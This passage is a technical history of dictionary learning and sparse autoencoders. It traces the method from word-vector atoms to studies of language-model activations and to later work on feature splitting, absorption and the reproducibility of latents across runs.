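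Arora and colleagues tested the theory on pseudowords, made-up words whose meanings are known. They picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair throughout Wikipedia with one pseudoword, and trained vectors for the pseudowords. With ten pairs, these vectors had a cosine of about 0.9 with the weighted sums that the theory predicts. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the cosine was still above 0.7. This is good evidence that a word's vector is a weighted sum of the vectors for its meanings, at least when the meanings are unrelated. The senses of a real word are often related, so the group also made sense vectors from the definitions and example sentences in the dictionary WordNet. The best combination of a word's sense vectors had an average cosine of 0.72 to 0.76 with the word's own vector. The best combination of three random vectors in 300 dimensions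 would reach only about 0.1, but vectors made from other words' definitions would have been a harder baseline.

These tests concern only the sum, so the group tested the atoms by using them to sort short texts by the sense of an ambiguous word. With five clusters per word, their method scored a V-measure of 11.5 and an F-score of 46.4, both out of 100, against 14.5 and 44.1 for a strong rival method. The V-measure tends to favour many clusters and this F-score tends to favour few, so neither method clearly won.

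The group also devised a "police lineup" test, in which the program is given an ambiguous word and 20 candidate senses, each described by eight related words, and has to pick out the real ones. For *bat*, the real senses include *nocturnal, mouse, wing, cave* and *hitting, ball, cricket*, while *court, law, lawyer* is a decoy. When the program chose four senses per word, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the real senses, about as good as graduate students who were not native speakers of English. Because 2,000 atoms are too few to distinguish all the senses in a dictionary, the program used the word's own vector as well as its atoms, so the result doesn't show how well the atoms would do alone.

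### From words to activations

Olshausen later worked on dictionaries for language with Zhang, Chen and colleagues. In *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (2019), they learned 1,000 atoms from GloVe vectors, allowing only non-negative amounts of each, and named the atoms by reading their top words. They describe *apple* as a combination of technology, fruit, dessert and organism. The dictionary also revealed peculiarities of the training data. *King* had a "bedding" part in vectors trained on web pages, presumably because of king-size beds, but not in vectors trained on Wikipedia.

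The group could not identify a meaning for somewhat under 10% of the atoms. Some of these atoms collected either rare words or common ones, an effect of word frequency that also appears in the word vectors.

They also used the atoms to improve analogies. For questions about gender, they accepted an answer such as *queen* only if it scored higher on the "female" atoms than the male words in that part of the test did. GloVe's accuracy rose from 72.7% to 78.0%. But this method uses the other words in the category, which the usual arithmetic does not, so the extra information may explain as much of the gain as the atoms do.

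All these dictionaries give a word the same description wherever it occurs. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun, Chen and colleagues, again including Olshausen, applied the method to the activations of BERT, a language model with 12 layers and 768 numbers per token at each layer. Each layer adds its results to what it receives from the layer below, so components can persist from layer to layer. The group therefore learned a single dictionary for all the layers. They also reduced the influence of frequent words, which would otherwise have dominated the training.

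One atom responded to *left* as a verb, as in "the mob eventually left". At the lowest layer it was equally active for every use of *left*, but by layer 4 it almost completely separated the verb from the other uses. A classifier using only this atom's activation identified the verb with an F-score of 96.5, compared with 96.3 for a version of BERT trained to tag parts of speech. Yun and colleagues present this as a win over supervised methods, but their classifier also learned from labelled examples, and it had to handle only one word, for which they had already picked out a suitable atom. They do not report a fairer comparison, with a classifier trained on *left* alone using all 768 numbers.

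Other atoms responded to patterns that no list of word senses would contain, such as a measurement followed by its conversion ("56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)") or any repeated phrase. One atom seemed to detect strings of adjectives, and the group wrote new sentences to test this interpretation. Its activation was 9.5 for "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun" and 9.2 for a different set of favourable adjectives. It fell to 8.2 for unfavourable adjectives and 6.2 for neutral ones like *electronic*, and was zero for an unrelated sentence. The neutral adjectives formed a string just as the others did, so the atom seems to respond to opinions as well as to strings of adjectives.

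Top examples alone would not have revealed this, and some of the other labels look doubtful for the same reason. Yun and colleagues labelled one atom "past tense", but nearly all the examples they print for it are about organizations that ranked, reviewed or released something, as in "Rolling Stone ranked". A narrower label would fit those examples better. Deciding between the two labels would require sentences like "the mob eventually left", which have a past-tense verb but don't mention an organization of this kind.

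## Sparse autoencoders on language models, 2021 to 2024

Neurons are the obvious candidates for a neural network's units, and some respond to one recognizable thing, such as curves in an image. Others, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a vision model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Yun and colleagues had the same problem with BERT, where the individual numbers in an activation had no clear meaning, and they tried a dictionary because dictionaries had worked for word vectors. Anthropic's researchers came to dictionaries through a theory of why neurons are polysemantic.

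### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed that a layer of a network represents more features than it has neurons because each feature has its own direction and the directions overlap. They called this arrangement superposition. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. When one feature is active, the features that overlap with it look slightly active too. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. Most tokens have nothing to do with Martin Luther King, for example, so a feature for him rarely interferes with others.

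Five features fit into two dimensions if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Suppose only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1. The dot product of the activation with each direction is then 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the last two. Subtracting 0.31 before the ReLU also removes the neighbours, and making the directions slightly longer restores feature 1's value to 1.

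The scheme fails when features 1 and 3 are active together. Their directions sum to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2, which lies between them, so the network detects feature 2 and misses the two active ones. If such pairs are rare, the scheme is still better on average than storing two features properly and ignoring the other three.

To find out whether training would produce such an arrangement, Elhage and colleagues made artificial data with n features. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network compresses the list x to m numbers and tries to rebuild it:

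h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Training minimizes Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

With five features and two dimensions, what the network stored depended on how sparse the features were. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions, because it could not filter out the interference. Researchers at Redwood Research and DeepMind reproduced the main results.

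The experiment proves that a network can learn superposition, but Elhage and colleagues had built the sparse features into the data. They thought it very unclear how much of the result would carry over to real networks. Their main evidence from real networks was the existence of polysemantic neurons, which the hypothesis was meant to explain.

Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly in that context but has to guess among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If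 it fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, but the average loss falls to ln 2, or 0.69. Bricken and colleagues still came to favour superposition, based on what they found with their dictionaries rather than on the polysemantic neurons.

### Encoder, decoder and penalty

If superposition is real, finding the features is a dictionary-learning problem with more atoms than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues called this problem fairly standard, apart from its enormous size. Repeating Olshausen and Field's search for the best amount of each atom would be slow for billions of tokens, so most researchers used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), as SPINE had done for word vectors. Bricken and colleagues also worried that a more powerful method might recover information that the network itself cannot read, since the network, like an SAE, has to work with one simple layer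 at a time.

For an activation x, the encoder computes the latents z, and the decoder rebuilds x from them:

z = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

The columns of W_d are the atoms, and b_d and bₑ are constants that the autoencoder learns. Take activations of two numbers, three latents, and constants of zero. For the activation (4, 4), the encoder's dot products and the latents are:

| Latent | Encoder weights | Atom | Dot product with (4, 4) | After the ReLU |
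| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, −0.75) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1.25) | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | (−0.8, −0.6) | (−0.8, −0.6) | −5.6 | 0 |

The decoder then adds 1 × (1, 0) and 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives (4, 4) exactly. The encoder weights of latents 1 and 2 differ from their atoms because the two atoms overlap. If latent 1 had used its atom (1, 0) as its encoder weights, it would have been 4 instead of 1, because it would also have picked up most of latent 2's contribution.

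Training adjusts all the weights to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty. At λ = 0.1, the example, which uses two latents, has no error and a penalty of 0.6, for a total of 0.6. Using latent 2 alone would rebuild (3, 4), with an error of 1 and a penalty of 0.5, for a total of 1.5, so using two latents is better. At λ = 2, the totals are 12 for two latents and 11 for one, so using one is better. The atoms normally have a fixed length of 1, for the same reason that Olshausen and Field controlled the lengths of theirs.

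The sparsity penalty also makes every active latent too small. A reader's comment on Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022) illustrates this with a single latent z that has to reconstruct the number 2. The loss (2 − z)² + z is lowest at z = 1.5, not 2. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) avoided this with a TopK autoencoder, which keeps the k largest encoder outputs and sets the others to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. The experimenter chooses the number of active latents directly instead of adjusting the penalty weight λ to reach it. A typical choice is 64, which *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports for two small open models. But a fixed k gives every token the same number of active latents, even if a comma needs fewer than a technical term.

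During training, many latents become zero for every input. They then receive no gradient, so they stay at zero. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset these dead latents to match activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly. Gao and colleagues added a term to the loss that revived almost all of theirs.

### The founding experiments

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the start-up Conjecture began with artificial activations built from twice as many known directions as dimensions. For each known direction, they found the most similar atom in the dictionary, then averaged the cosine similarities. The autoencoder recovered the directions almost completely, even with a dictionary several times too large, as long as λ was within about a tenfold range. When λ was too low, it reconstructed the data well but got the directions wrong, so a low reconstruction error is not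 evidence that a dictionary contains the right units. A later post, *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, confirmed the artificial-data result.

Nobody has a list of the correct directions for a real model, so the Conjecture group compared dictionaries of different sizes. They reasoned that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so dictionaries that were large enough should match. On a small six-layer language model, they matched poorly. The group's post still mentioned very weak evidence of more than 100,000 features in a model that represents each token with 256 numbers. In a later comment, its author regretted giving a figure because many people had read too much into it, and suspected that the experiment had involved too little training.

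In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used two open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They worked mainly on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results. It has 512 numbers per token in the smaller model, and their dictionaries ranged from half to eight times the activation's size. GPT-4 read text that activated a latent and wrote a description of it. A second model used the description to predict the latent's activations on other text, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real activations.

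The latents scored much better than random directions, individual dimensions and principal components in the early layers. By layer 4 they scored no better than independent component analysis, an older method that finds directions with unusually uneven activity, and in the last layer they scored barely better than the alternatives. The scores were also modest in absolute terms. Cunningham and colleagues printed the first five latents in one dictionary, without selecting among them, and these scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

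In their other test, Cunningham and colleagues changed the model's behaviour. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the larger Pythia model should continue with *Bob*. They ran it on the same text with *Vanessa* in place of *Bob*, recorded the latents, and copied some of the values into the original run. They needed to copy fewer latents than principal components to bring the predictions equally close to those for *Vanessa*. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so sparsity seems to have been responsible.

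The reconstructions lost a good deal of information. Replacing one layer of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Cunningham and colleagues also varied λ and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no sharp bend in the curve. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct dictionary. Chao had reached a similar conclusion about phonemes in 1934.

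Bricken and colleagues chose a much simpler model, with one layer of 512 neurons, and studied it in much more detail. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on eight billion activations, and concentrated on one with 4,096. One of its latents responds to Arabic script, which accounts for only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate this latent and 98% of those that activate it strongly. No neuron responds similarly. Turning the latent off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and a model trained from another seed had a latent whose activity correlated with this one's at 0.91.

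Bricken and colleagues say they picked such examples because they were easy to analyse. To judge the rest, one of them rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The samples came from the whole range of activation, because many neurons seem to have one meaning until someone checks their weaker responses. The median score was 12 for samples from latents and 0 for those from neurons, on a scale where the group considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Relying on a single rater from the research team is a weakness, but the blind rating and the full range of activations make this a better test than a list of top examples. The group also published every latent for readers to inspect, which goes further than the table of randomly chosen word classes that Brown and colleagues printed in 1992.

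The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, and the dictionary with 4,096 latents had three. One of the three responds mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third, which nobody had been looking for, seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it and found that they contained ordinary text.

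By 2024 researchers were asking whether the method would work on commercial models. In May of that year Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet with dictionaries of up to 34 million latents. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When they held this latent at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained TopK autoencoders with up to 16 million latents on GPT-2 small and GPT-4. At the same squared error, TopK reconstructions damaged the models' predictions less than reconstructions from the other kinds of autoencoder they tried. The results for the two models agreed, though they were less confident in the one for GPT-4. Both projects showed that the method could run at scale. The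 bridge latent is memorable, but it is little evidence of what a typical latent is like, just as the class of weekdays was little evidence of what a typical Brown cluster was like.

### What had changed since word classes

Brown clustering puts every occurrence of a word in the same class, whereas a latent responds to a token in its context, and many latents can be active at once. Cunningham and colleagues found separate latents for the apostrophes in words like *we'll* and *don't*, and Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary with more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to *the*, each in a different kind of text. In 1995, Schütze had already classified occurrences instead of words, but he used one neighbour on each side, while an activation can reflect everything earlier in the text.

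Unlike a word class, which is supposed to describe English, a latent is supposed to describe one particular network. The network's activations reflect both the text and what the network does with it, so a dictionary could find real patterns in the text that the network never uses. To check for this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries in each of the model's weight matrices and trained an autoencoder on the scrambled model. Many of the resulting latents responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. This is a good null baseline, much stricter than randomly assigned classes, because it keeps the text and all its word frequencies. But the researchers judged the result by inspection and invited readers to do the same. A blind rating like the one they gave the real latents would have been more convincing.

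The greatest advantage over linguistics is that researchers can alter the network. Anthropic points out that researchers can record every neuron, silence or stimulate it, and test the response to any input. Harris could ask a speaker whether "the asleep wolf ran" was acceptable, but he could not disable the speaker's class of adjectives and observe the effect. Interventions also help with a problem in the substitutability score for word classes and the projection measure of gender bias, which both relied on the same information as the methods they evaluated. An SAE is trained only on activations at one layer, not on what the rest of the network does with them, so a latent whose effects fit its description has passed a largely separate test.

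An effect on the output is still not enough evidence by itself, because pushing an activation far in almost any direction will have some effect. The comparison with principal components in the *Vanessa* experiment is more informative than a single striking intervention because it tests whether latents work better than other directions.

### Who borrowed from whom

The influence of sparse coding on SAEs is well documented. Elhage and colleagues cite Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper for the assumption that features are sparse. The Conjecture group started from the work of Elhage and colleagues and cited Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper. Cunningham and colleagues, supervised by Sharkey, describe their problem as equivalent to the one in the 1997 paper. Bricken and colleagues thank Olshausen for comments and credit the Conjecture group with concentrating on SAEs when Anthropic was exploring them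 as one of several approaches. According to the replication post, Trenton Bricken had replicated Conjecture's results on artificial data.

Word vectors also belong in this history, though their place is less certain. Olshausen and Yubei Chen co-wrote both the 2019 paper by Zhang and colleagues on a dictionary for word vectors and the 2021 paper on a dictionary for BERT. The BERT paper cites Faruqui and Arora and introduces its method with the earlier example of *apple*. So the method passed from images to word vectors and then to a language model, partly through the same people.

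The researchers of 2022 and 2023 seem to have drawn mostly on work outside research on word vectors. Elhage and colleagues cite Mikolov's arithmetic with *king* and *queen* as evidence that features are directions, but they trace the idea of superposition in neural networks to polysemantic neurons and to a study of storing several models in one set of weights. They don't list Arora's work on word senses as an origin, even though its dictionary had far more atoms than dimensions, which amounts to superposition. Their discussion of related work mainly covers neuroscience, learning representations with separate meaningful dimensions, and compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse list from a few measurements.

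Cunningham and colleagues call their approach similar to Yun and colleagues', but cite no work on word vectors. Bricken and colleagues, writing at about the same time, credit Faruqui, Arora, Subramanian, Zhang and Yun, mostly in a sentence each. They mention that Subramanian's group had used a sparse autoencoder, but compare their choice of method to Conjecture's. They also describe Yun and colleagues' BERT dictionary as having fewer atoms than dimensions, whereas Yun and colleagues say their dictionaries typically have more. The researchers acknowledged the older work as a precedent, but there is little sign that they built on its details.

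Citations can overstate influence. Brunila and LaViolette found that modern work on word meaning cites Harris and Firth much more than it discusses them, and a list of precedents in a paper on SAEs may also overstate their influence.

The link between sparse autoencoders and the earlier work of Harris and Brown clustering is only one of resemblance. Cunningham and colleagues cite neither, and Bricken and colleagues begin their account of earlier dictionary learning with word vectors. Yet the same problems came up. McMahon and Smith reran their program to see which classes recurred, and Bricken and colleagues compared models trained from different seeds. Chang and colleagues had people pick out the odd word in a topic, while Cunningham and colleagues had a language model predict feature activations. Anyone looking for units without labels needs to know whether the units are stable and what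 they mean, so similar tests do not require a common source.

Saphra and Wiegreffe explain why so much earlier work went unread. They describe two communities that studied language models separately. One grew out of computational linguistics and was publishing analyses of neural language models by 2016. The other called itself mechanistic interpretability, a term Chris Olah coined in 2020 for work on image models, to distinguish it from methods that highlight important pixels. That group turned to language in 2021. Many of its newer members came from outside the field out of worry about the dangers of AI, and until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers. The reading lists in popular guides for newcomers often began with work from 2021 or 2022. Researchers in the older community complained publicly that the newer one was reinventing their methods.

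Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older community, so this is partly one side's account of a dispute. But they also credit the newcomers with making the subject popular, and the reference lists broadly support their account.

Saphra and Wiegreffe consider two criticisms of word vectors still relevant to modern methods that rely on correlations: the weak link between the vectors' properties and practical performance, and the influence of word frequency. They add that SAEs need resource-intensive causal tests, just as the study of single neurons did.

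Latents that rarely fired were an early problem for SAEs. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, replicated the main results of Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model and found that more than half the latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these had almost the same encoder weights, and on one input 95% of them fired together. Autoencoders trained with other random seeds learned the same shared direction, which suggests that it belongs to the model and not to the autoencoder, but Nanda could not work out what it meant. An autoencoder trained to avoid that direction learned another such group with a different shared direction.

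## Whether another run, size or method finds the same features, 2024 to 2026

Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that a large enough dictionary might contain a model's true features. If so, good dictionaries for the same layer should largely agree. By 2024 researchers had enough dictionaries to check this, including Google DeepMind's large Gemma Scope collection for its Gemma 2 models. Some compared dictionaries of different sizes, others compared dictionaries that differed only in their random seed, and a third group questioned whether a feature has to be a single direction.

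### Adding latents to a smaller dictionary

As a dictionary grows, several narrower latents often replace one broad one. Researchers call this feature splitting, and the standard example is the three base64 latents that Bricken and colleagues found. Splitting alone would be fairly harmless, since a small dictionary would then be a coarser version of a large one.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic. A unit is atomic if it doesn't divide into smaller ones. To test completeness, they added a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it rises, the smaller dictionary already had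 that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

They did this with eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. Latents whose atoms had a cosine below 0.7 with every atom in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error, because they captured things the smaller dictionary missed altogether. The 1,536-latent dictionary had 657 such latents when compared with the 768-latent one, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary's squared error was 3.29 on text where this latent was active and 2.70 elsewhere, a gap twice as large as the larger dictionary's.

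The other latents overlapped with old ones, but some resembled two or more at once, which splitting does not explain. Leask and colleagues illustrate the likely cause with three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active at a time. If the colour and shape directions are at right angles and each contributes an amount of 1, the usual sparsity penalty is proportional to 2 for the six latents and 1.41 for the nine. A large dictionary therefore tends to include a "blue square" latent even if colour and shape vary independently.

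To look for such combinations, the group trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 atoms of one dictionary. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents, of which about four were active for each atom. It divided an Albert Einstein latent into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It divided a latent for the Android operating system into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

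Leask and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units. Their case is stronger against completeness than against atomicity. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the atoms, so the parts left out much of what distinguishes one latent from another. A meta-SAE of a different size would presumably have produced different parts. A model might well use Einstein as a single unit even though the direction for Einstein overlaps with those for science and Germany. The study also covered only two models and no very large dictionaries.

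### A latent for S that misses *short*

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a more troublesome form of splitting by using a property with known answers, the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a direction from labelled examples, and looked for the latent closest to that direction. No dictionary's latents identified first letters as well as the probes did.

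One latent in Gemma 2 2B seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F-score of 0.81. It did not activate on *short*, even though the model could name that word's first letter and the probe for S classified it correctly. A latent specific to *short* activated instead. This latent's atom had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

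Turning off the *short* latent greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent's atom, turning off the latent no longer had a significant effect. The *short* latent had therefore taken over the first-letter information, an effect they call feature absorption.

Absorption happens because every occurrence of *short* is also a word that starts with S. Suppose "starts with S" is the direction (1, 0) and everything else about *short* is (0, 1), so that the activation for *short* is (1, 1):

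| | Latents active for *short* | Total activity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| One atom (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1.41 |

Both options rebuild the activation exactly, but the second has a lower penalty. In a TopK autoencoder, it also frees a place for another latent. The S latent keeps its atom for other words but has to stay off for *short*. In artificial data with four known directions, an autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only with another.

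Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure counts a word only if the main latents are completely off and one other latent has by far the largest effect, so it probably underestimates absorption.

Some splitting causes no such trouble. One dictionary had separate latents for words starting with a lowercase *l* and a capital *L*, which are easy to combine. Absorption is harder to notice, because the examples that activate the S latent all start with S. A person who relied on a latent for deceptive behaviour could miss the kinds of deception that have their own latents.

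### Whether the splitting ends

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), Dorrell showed that splitting and absorption follow from the training objective. An optimal dictionary cannot contain a latent that is active only when another one is. Since every Labrador is a dog, it cannot contain both a "Labrador" latent and a complete "dog" latent. It must either replace "dog" with latents for the separate breeds (splitting) or keep a "dog" latent that is off for Labradors (absorption). A missing general latent is therefore not evidence that the model lacks the general concept.

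The same reasoning suggests that splitting continues as dictionaries grow. If two latents with different atoms together reconstruct an activation, a single latent pointing in that activation's direction can reconstruct it with a smaller penalty. With no limit on size, the best dictionary can have a separate latent for every distinct direction in the data.

Dorrell checked the rule about pairs on a GPT-2 dictionary and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. Violations appeared when the dictionary processed French, German or computer code, which differed from its training text. But a dictionary can satisfy these conditions without being optimal. Dorrell also derived them for the plain penalty on total activity, not for TopK.

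Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a model has a fixed list of M feature directions, that each of its vectors is exactly a weighted sum of at most K of them, and that the amount of each feature can be worked out from the vector. They prove that if the data cover the combinations of K features thoroughly enough, no other exact dictionary is as compact. Every exact dictionary needs at least K active features, and any with fewer than M atoms needs at least 2K for some inputs.

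Real dictionaries are too small to hold every feature and only approximate the data. Under further assumptions, the theory predicts that a small dictionary will still contain the most common features and that larger ones will keep these and add rarer ones. General features that disappear through splitting should eventually return.

The group tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the atoms in the 4,096-latent dictionaries matched an atom in every larger dictionary with a cosine of at least 0.7. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their atoms. Principal components shared at most 15%, so similarity between the collections does not explain all the agreement.

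Some general features did return. With 512 latents, one general latent for *a* covered at least 88% of the cases for each of the prefixes *ah*, *ab*, *ap* and *as*. With 2,048 latents, the general latent covered only 24% of the *ab* cases, because *ab* had its own latent. The general latent improved again in the largest dictionaries. But the drop in coverage disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the small dictionaries as many active latents as the largest ones.

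This partly reconciles the two theories. Dorrell's penalty applies to all activity, so replacing two latents with one always reduces it. A TopK autoencoder that allows more active latents than it needs gains much less from this replacement, and some of the splitting in earlier work may have come from allowing too few active latents.

I would not yet extend the 70% figure to ordinary language models, since Peng and colleagues did not test activations from any. Their theorem does not show that a fixed list of features exists. But their results count against the view that larger dictionaries only replace broad latents with narrower ones. Some old latents were also poor units. One latent in a 4,096-latent dictionary responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and a question about the robots in *Transformers*. The largest dictionary represented these three subjects with separate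 latents.

### The same data with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed that set their starting weights.

Latents have no natural order, so latent 5 in one run need not correspond to latent 5 in another. Paulo and Belrose paired each latent with exactly one in the other run, choosing the pairs that maximized the average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the atoms. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

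Two runs of a 32,768-latent dictionary for the small model Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents. With a 131,072-latent dictionary for Llama 3 8B, two runs shared 30%. Even across nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a run had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. A single run is therefore likely to miss some interpretable latents.

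Agreement depends heavily on the method. It fell when Paulo and Belrose used more latents or allowed more of them to be active, and rose with longer training. It was higher for older autoencoders with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty than for TopK ones. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries had found more than 90% of latents in common. The neighbour lists of word vectors had similarly depended on the seed and the training method.

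In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. About 52% of the latents had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% had one in at most 5% of them. On average, a latent had a match in 75% of the other runs, which is much higher than the figures from Paulo and Belrose, probably because the models and dictionary sizes differed and because only the atoms had to match.

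The unstable latents were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Turning off a set of unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than turning off a quarter as many stable ones. The descriptions of the unstable latents mostly concerned surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words.

When a latent fails to reappear, the new dictionary may still cover the same part of the space with different atoms. Suppose activations are spread evenly over a plane. One run might learn atoms at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another might learn atoms at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both sets describe the plane equally well, but the nearest atoms are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so no latent matches.

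Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions among the unstable atoms of one run accurately described the unstable atoms of other runs. But by their measure, the unstable atoms occupied about 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones, so the shared region is still very large. They do not claim that this explains every unstable latent.

More training helped only up to a point. Between 10 million and 10 billion training tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much data a dictionary needs. They compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens, using the strict definition of a shared latent from Paulo and Belrose. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B, where BatchTopK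 is a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents instead of the number for each token:

| Training tokens | Shared latents, ReLU | Shared latents, BatchTopK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

With 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already very close to the full run's, but most latents did not match. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that individual latents have stabilized.

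These figures may overstate how well independent runs would agree. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the latent has the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose had raised a similar concern about Gemma Scope, whose dictionaries all started from the same seed. They suggested that this may have helped another group match latents between layers.

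### Days of the week on a circle

All these comparisons treat a feature as one direction that can be more or less active. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need two or more dimensions and excluded any that break down into simpler ones. Latitude and longitude, for example, could count as two separate features if they vary independently. A list of dog breeds also breaks down, because a dog has only one breed at a time.

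Their search started from ordinary sparse autoencoders:

1. Group latents whose atoms have high cosines with each other.
2. Rebuild the activations using only the latents in one group.
3. Plot the results along their main directions of variation, and look for shapes that do not break down into simpler features.

In GPT-2, different groups of latents represented the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. The days and months also formed circles in the larger model Mistral 7B, much like the circle of months in word vectors.

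A circle lies in a plane, so a few atoms at right angles could describe it exactly, but most points would then need two active latents. For a point of length 1 halfway between two such atoms, the total activity is 1.41, compared with 1 for a single atom pointing at it. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower with many atoms spaced around the circle. If only one latent is active at a time, the largest squared error for any point on the circle is 0.5 with four evenly spaced atoms, 0.15 with eight and 0.04 with sixteen. Each increase in dictionary size improves the fit, so the latents keep splitting although the circle has not changed.

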